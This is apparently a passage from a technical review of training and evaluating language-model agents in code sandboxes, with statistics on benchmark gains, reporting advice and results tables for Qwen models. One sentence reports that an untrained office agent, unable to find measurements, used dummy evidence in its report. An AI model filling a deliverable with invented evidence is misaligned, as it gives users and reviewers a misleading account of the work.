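Suppose a model solves 150 of 300 questions with plain prompting and 165 with the sandbox, a gain of 5 points. If b is 25 and c is 10, the standard error is about 2.0 points, and the gain is probably real. McNemar's test supports this, since 35 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 10 only about 1.7% of the time. If b is 75 and c is 60, the gain is still 5 points but the standard error is 3.9, so pairing hardly helps. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so readers can't make this calculation unless the researchers publish the result for each question.

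*Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) uses paired tests to compare two ways of describing tools to agents. In two new runs on 800 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy ran from −3.1 to 3.9 points, so neither was clearly more accurate. But one used about 30% fewer tokens, which is a good reason to choose it.

The same agent can also score differently when it repeats the same tasks. In Hajimiri and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of the plain web agent's score over three runs ranged from 0.5 to 4.8 points, depending on the model and website. Kapoor and colleagues had to rely mostly on single runs because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. Repeated runs reduce this noise, but reducing the uncertainty from a small task set requires more tasks.

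Choosing the best of many setups also introduces error, because its score on the questions used to choose it is usually too high. Lu and colleagues had a model design strategies for 30 benchmarks and selected one for each. The chosen strategies beat the baseline by an average of 4.3 points on the questions used for selection, but by only 0.7 points on new questions. A developer who tries ten sandbox prompts but only one plain prompt, then reports the best score on the same questions, gives the sandbox a similar advantage.

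### What a report should state

- The model version, benchmark version and dates of the runs.
- The full instructions for both conditions, and how many versions the researchers tried.
- The limits on turns, tokens, time and money, including whether the token count covers rereading.
- The actual cost of each condition, and the score of several plain attempts at the same cost, with the method of choosing among them.
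- The network rules, how the researchers checked for copied answers, and how they scored any they found.
- The guaranteed and maximum memory and processors, and the number of technical failures.
- The number of runs per question, the result for each question, and a confidence interval for the paired difference.

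## Training models to use the sandbox

A model like Qwen3-4B, which did worse at mathematics when given a computer, probably needs practice using the computer more than further training in mathematics. Access to a sandbox alone is often not enough for agents that analyse images either. In *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026), one existing agent's score rose only from 34.5% to 35.0% when it was moved into a new sandbox without retraining, and another agent did substantially worse.

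Cheng and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-Coder inside their sandbox with reinforcement learning, a method they call LLM-in-Sandbox-RL.

### Practice on ordinary reading tasks

The training tasks are questions about encyclopedia articles, fiction, news, academic tests and similar texts. None come from the benchmarks used for testing. Training works as follows:

1. The training software takes a text and a series of related questions about it.
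2. It saves the text as files in the sandbox. It splits a long text into several files, so a research paper becomes `introduction.txt`, `methods.txt` and so on. If there is only one file, it adds others from the same dataset as distractors.
3. The prompt gives earlier questions from the series with their answers, then asks a new one. It also tells the model where to find the files and where to save its answer.
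4. The model makes eight separate attempts, each with at most 100 turns and 65,536 tokens.
5. A program scores the final answer. An attempt that exceeds its limits without submitting one earns zero.
6. The software compares the eight rewards and adjusts the model to make the actions in the better attempts more likely.

Suppose two of the eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so in the simplest version the two successes count as +0.75 each and the six failures as −0.25 each. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

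The method saves labor because nobody has to judge the individual steps, but the reward can be crude. For free-form answers, it measures how many words the answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. "The treaty did not end the war" contains four of the five words in "the treaty ended the war", so it would earn a fairly high reward despite meaning the opposite.

Qwen3-4B trained for 150 rounds of eight questions, or 9,600 attempts. Qwen3-Coder trained for only 50 rounds.

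### The small model's results

For comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained another copy of each model on the same questions as text only, without a computer. The table shows Qwen3-4B's scores, in per cent, when it answered with a computer and without one.

| Kind of task | Plain, before | Plain, text-only training | Plain, sandbox training | Sandbox, before | Sandbox, text-only training | Sandbox, sandbox training |
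|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 46.0 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 32.5 | 33.1 | 53.3 |
| Physics | 22.9 | 21.3 | 23.0 | 25.6 | 26.0 | 30.3 |
| Chemistry | 56.4 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 49.3 | 50.4 | 63.3 |
| Biomedicine | 10.2 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Long documents | 8.6 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 14.1 | 17.6 |
| Instruction following | 33.7 | 35.3 | 33.7 | 29.0 | 34.0 | 38.7 |
| Average | 29.6 | 29.3 | 31.2 | 26.1 | 28.4 | 36.1 |

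Sandbox training raised the average sandbox score by 10 points, compared with about 2 for text-only training, so practice with the computer mattered much more than the reading material. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a much larger model. A version trained on difficult reasoning without tool-use data did poorly on most agent benchmarks, and adding tool-use data substantially narrowed the gap to a comparable Qwen model.

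The largest gains partly reflect how badly Qwen3-4B used the sandbox before training. Its mathematics score in the sandbox rose by 20.8 points, but the trained model with the sandbox scored only 7.3 points higher than the original model without it. The second difference averaged 6.4 points across the six kinds of task. That average is more useful for deciding whether to train a small model and give it a sandbox, since the alternative is to use the original model with plain prompting.

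He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the training in *Agent Lightning v1.0* with the same small model, the original harness and a slightly different learning algorithm. The average reward on held-out questions rose from 51.9% to 70.2%. This confirms that the model learns the reading tasks, but they didn't report tests in mathematics or science.

### Fewer turns, but not more computation

After training, Qwen3-4B averaged 7.0 turns per task, down from 23.7. The share of turns with computation rose from 2.9% to 7.2%, and the share with file operations rose from 2.9% to 7.3%. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as greater use of the computer. However, the shares rose because the model took far fewer turns that did neither. The number of turns with computation fell from about 0.7 per task to 0.5, and the number with file operations fell by about the same amount.

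A correct answer received the same reward after 90 turns as after five, so the reward didn't directly favour short runs. Aimless exploration could still lower the reward, because it made an attempt more likely to reach a limit or end with a wrong answer.

This fits a hypothesis by Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, that reinforcement learning mostly teaches an agent when and how to combine skills it already has. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) similarly attributes a programming model's improvement to "a way of finishing work" rather than to new knowledge. The model's median run fell from 150 to 98 steps on one benchmark and from 102 to 78 on another.

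### Mixed results for the larger model

Qwen3-Coder, with 30 billion parameters, already used the sandbox well and gained much less from training.

| Kind of task | Plain, before | Plain, text-only training | Plain, sandbox training | Sandbox, before | Sandbox, text-only training | Sandbox, sandbox training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 28.1 | 29.8 | 41.5 | 40.9 | 42.7 |
| Physics | 23.9 | 23.9 | 25.4 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 29.3 |
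| Chemistry | 48.7 | 50.5 | 49.1 | 54.0 | 57.1 | 56.7 |
| Biomedicine | 14.4 | 16.8 | 18.6 | 18.2 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
| Long documents | 24.6 | 26.5 | 24.6 | 23.9 | 21.9 | 36.1 |
| Instruction following | 34.7 | 34.0 | 31.7 | 40.3 | 39.3 | 38.0 |
| Average | 28.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 34.5 | 34.1 | 36.7 |

After training, Qwen3-Coder's sandbox scores fell by 0.6 points in biomedicine and 2.3 in instruction following, although Cheng and colleagues write that training improved performance in all domains. Most of its average gain in the sandbox came from long documents, without which the average rose by only 0.3 points.

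The 12.2-point gain on long documents is still valuable. Before training, Qwen3-Coder scored 30.5% with the documents in its prompt but 23.9% with them in files. After training, it scored 36.1% with files, so it had done worse with them earlier because it lacked skill at searching them. The model practises this skill in the training tasks.

The shorter training may explain some of the difference between the models. Neither model got worse at software engineering. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder's score rose from 45.0% to 48.0% and Qwen3-4B's from 11.2% to 12.8%.

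### Which training tasks worked best

Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B in the sandbox on mathematics problems, software repairs, and the reading tasks with the text in the prompt instead of files. The first six score columns show results in the sandbox.

| Training tasks | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Instruction following | Sandbox average | Plain average |
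|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 25.6 | 49.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 29.0 | 26.1 | 29.6 |
| Mathematics | 51.0 | 31.4 | 60.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 | 37.0 | 34.1 | 31.2 |
| Software repairs | 36.5 | 21.2 | 47.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 33.0 | 26.3 | 30.1 |
| Reading, text in prompt | 37.7 | 26.4 | 58.4 | 16.6 | 15.1 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 30.4 |
| Reading, text in files | 53.3 | 30.3 | 63.3 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 38.7 | 36.1 | 31.2 |

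Putting the text in files rather than the prompt raised the sandbox average by 4.7 points. Cheng and colleagues argue that files force the model to explore, whereas a model with the text in its prompt can answer without exploring. Training on the mathematics problems, which came with no documents, worked almost as well except on long documents. Practice at solving problems with code may therefore be enough for the other subjects. The table has one score per condition, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

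Training on software repairs hardly changed the average sandbox score, although it produced the best score on SWE-bench Verified (17.4%). A model that solves few software problems rarely earns a reward, so it has little to learn from. Stronger models may benefit more. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model only on software tasks and reports improvements in web research, web navigation and command-line work. Those are all agent tasks, though, so the result doesn't show that software training would help with science questions.

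### Does the skill carry over to plain prompting?

Cheng and colleagues report that training in the sandbox also improves answers given without it. For Qwen3-4B, the gains were 5.0 points in mathematics, 2.0 on long documents, 1.3 in chemistry, 0.6 in biomedicine, 0.1 in physics and none in instruction following. Any one of these gains could be due to chance. The mathematics test has 30 problems, so a gain of 5 points is one and a half problems.

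A comparison with text-only training gives the claim some support. For Qwen3-4B, sandbox training led to higher plain-prompting scores than text-only training on five of six kinds of task, and text-only training slightly lowered the average. For Qwen3-Coder, sandbox training led to higher scores on three of the six, and the two averages were nearly equal.

To explain the effect, Cheng and colleagues counted phrases such as "let's verify" in the models' plain answers, along with headings, bullet points and other formatting. They conclude that the models had learned to check their work and organise it in steps.

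| Model | Checking phrases per answer, before | After | Formatting elements per answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.22 | 36.91 | 19.13 | 20.64 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.77 | 0.88 | 10.30 | 16.12 |

These counts are weak evidence. A model can write "let's verify" without finding an error, and longer answers would contain more such phrases even if the model checked no more often. Cheng and colleagues don't give the same counts for text-only training, which might have produced a similar increase. The two models also changed in different ways, with one mostly adding checking phrases and the other mostly adding formatting.

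Other studies have found little or no carry-over. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes training two larger Qwen models on office tasks. Their scores on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed within the error bars. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training stage with terminal and software tasks changed scores on competition mathematics and instruction following by less than half a point. Both scores were already above 87%, so they had little room to rise.

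*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that an agent that answered questions about images gradually stopped using its tools during training, but still scored 1.1 points higher than one that had never had them. Early practice with tools may have helped it reason without them, although the difference is small.

### Learning to keep working on office files

In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained another version of Qwen3-4B on office work in a sandbox with a shell, web access and an image viewer. They built 4,000 tasks around real documents and spreadsheets from the web, and each task had a detailed list of grading criteria. They first trained the model to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's runs on 3,000 tasks, then used reinforcement learning on the other 1,000. Another model graded the finished files, and the reward was the share of the available points they earned, or zero if there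 were no files.

| | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, points earned (%) | 32.4 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| OfficeQA, correct (%) | 2.2 | 11.4 | 14.8 |
| Tool steps per task | 6.7 | 39.0 | 33.1 |
| Failed tool calls per task | 2.9 | 16.3 | 12.9 |
| Tasks completed (%) | 86.8 | 78.2 | 90.9 |
| Finished files checked again (%) | 0.5 | 91.7 | 95.8 |

OfficeQA consists of questions about documents. The last four rows describe the GDPval runs. A 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 48.0% on GDPval, slightly less than the trained small model. These scores are percentages of the points on a grading list, so they can't be compared with GDPval's original figures, which measure how often an agent matches a human expert.

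Most of the gain came from training the model to imitate a much stronger one, which LLM-in-Sandbox-RL doesn't do. Imitation also increased how often the agent failed to deliver a result, and reinforcement learning corrected this.

Training lengthened these runs, whereas it shortened Qwen3-4B's runs in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, because Qwen3-4B had been using turns aimlessly and this model had been stopping too soon. For a report about materials tests, the original model couldn't find the measurements it needed and used dummy evidence instead. The trained model worked through several errors, calculated the values and checked its charts. A limit of 20 turns would barely affect the original model, but it would cut off many of the trained model's runs and could hide most of what it had learned.

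Even after training, only 38.8% of the numbers in an average GDPval submission were traceable, so someone would still have to check the work.

### Other tasks and larger models

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers*, found the same reversal with video. Their agent extracts frames and transcripts with command-line tools. On a benchmark of long videos, Qwen3.5-9B scored 33% when it received the frames and transcript directly, 30% as an untrained agent and 53% after imitation and reinforcement learning. They rewarded correct answers and penalised malformed tool calls and answering without opening the video or audio. They didn't train a comparison model without the sandbox, so part of the gain may come from practice with video questions.

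Larger models can also improve at office work. Mercor, which sells training data, trained two models on 1,928 tasks written by experts. One of them, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, improved from 16.1% to 27.3% on APEX-Agents. Both models had typed tools and code execution during training. Most of the improvement remained when Mercor switched them to a harness with only a shell and file tools. It also carried over to command-line tasks, particularly for the smaller model, which had come to rely more on code during training.

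Training can produce such gains without a shell. In *EnterpriseGym Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6 in a simulated customer-support company with 23 specialised tools, and the model's success rate on new tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

Before training, Mercor's engineers read failed runs and repaired the harness. They installed missing Python packages, fixed a presentation tool that returned nothing even when it worked, and let the model retry malformed tool calls. These and similar changes raised the smaller model's average reward from 22.7% to 28.7% without any training. A full pass through the training tasks with the unrepaired harness would have added about as much.
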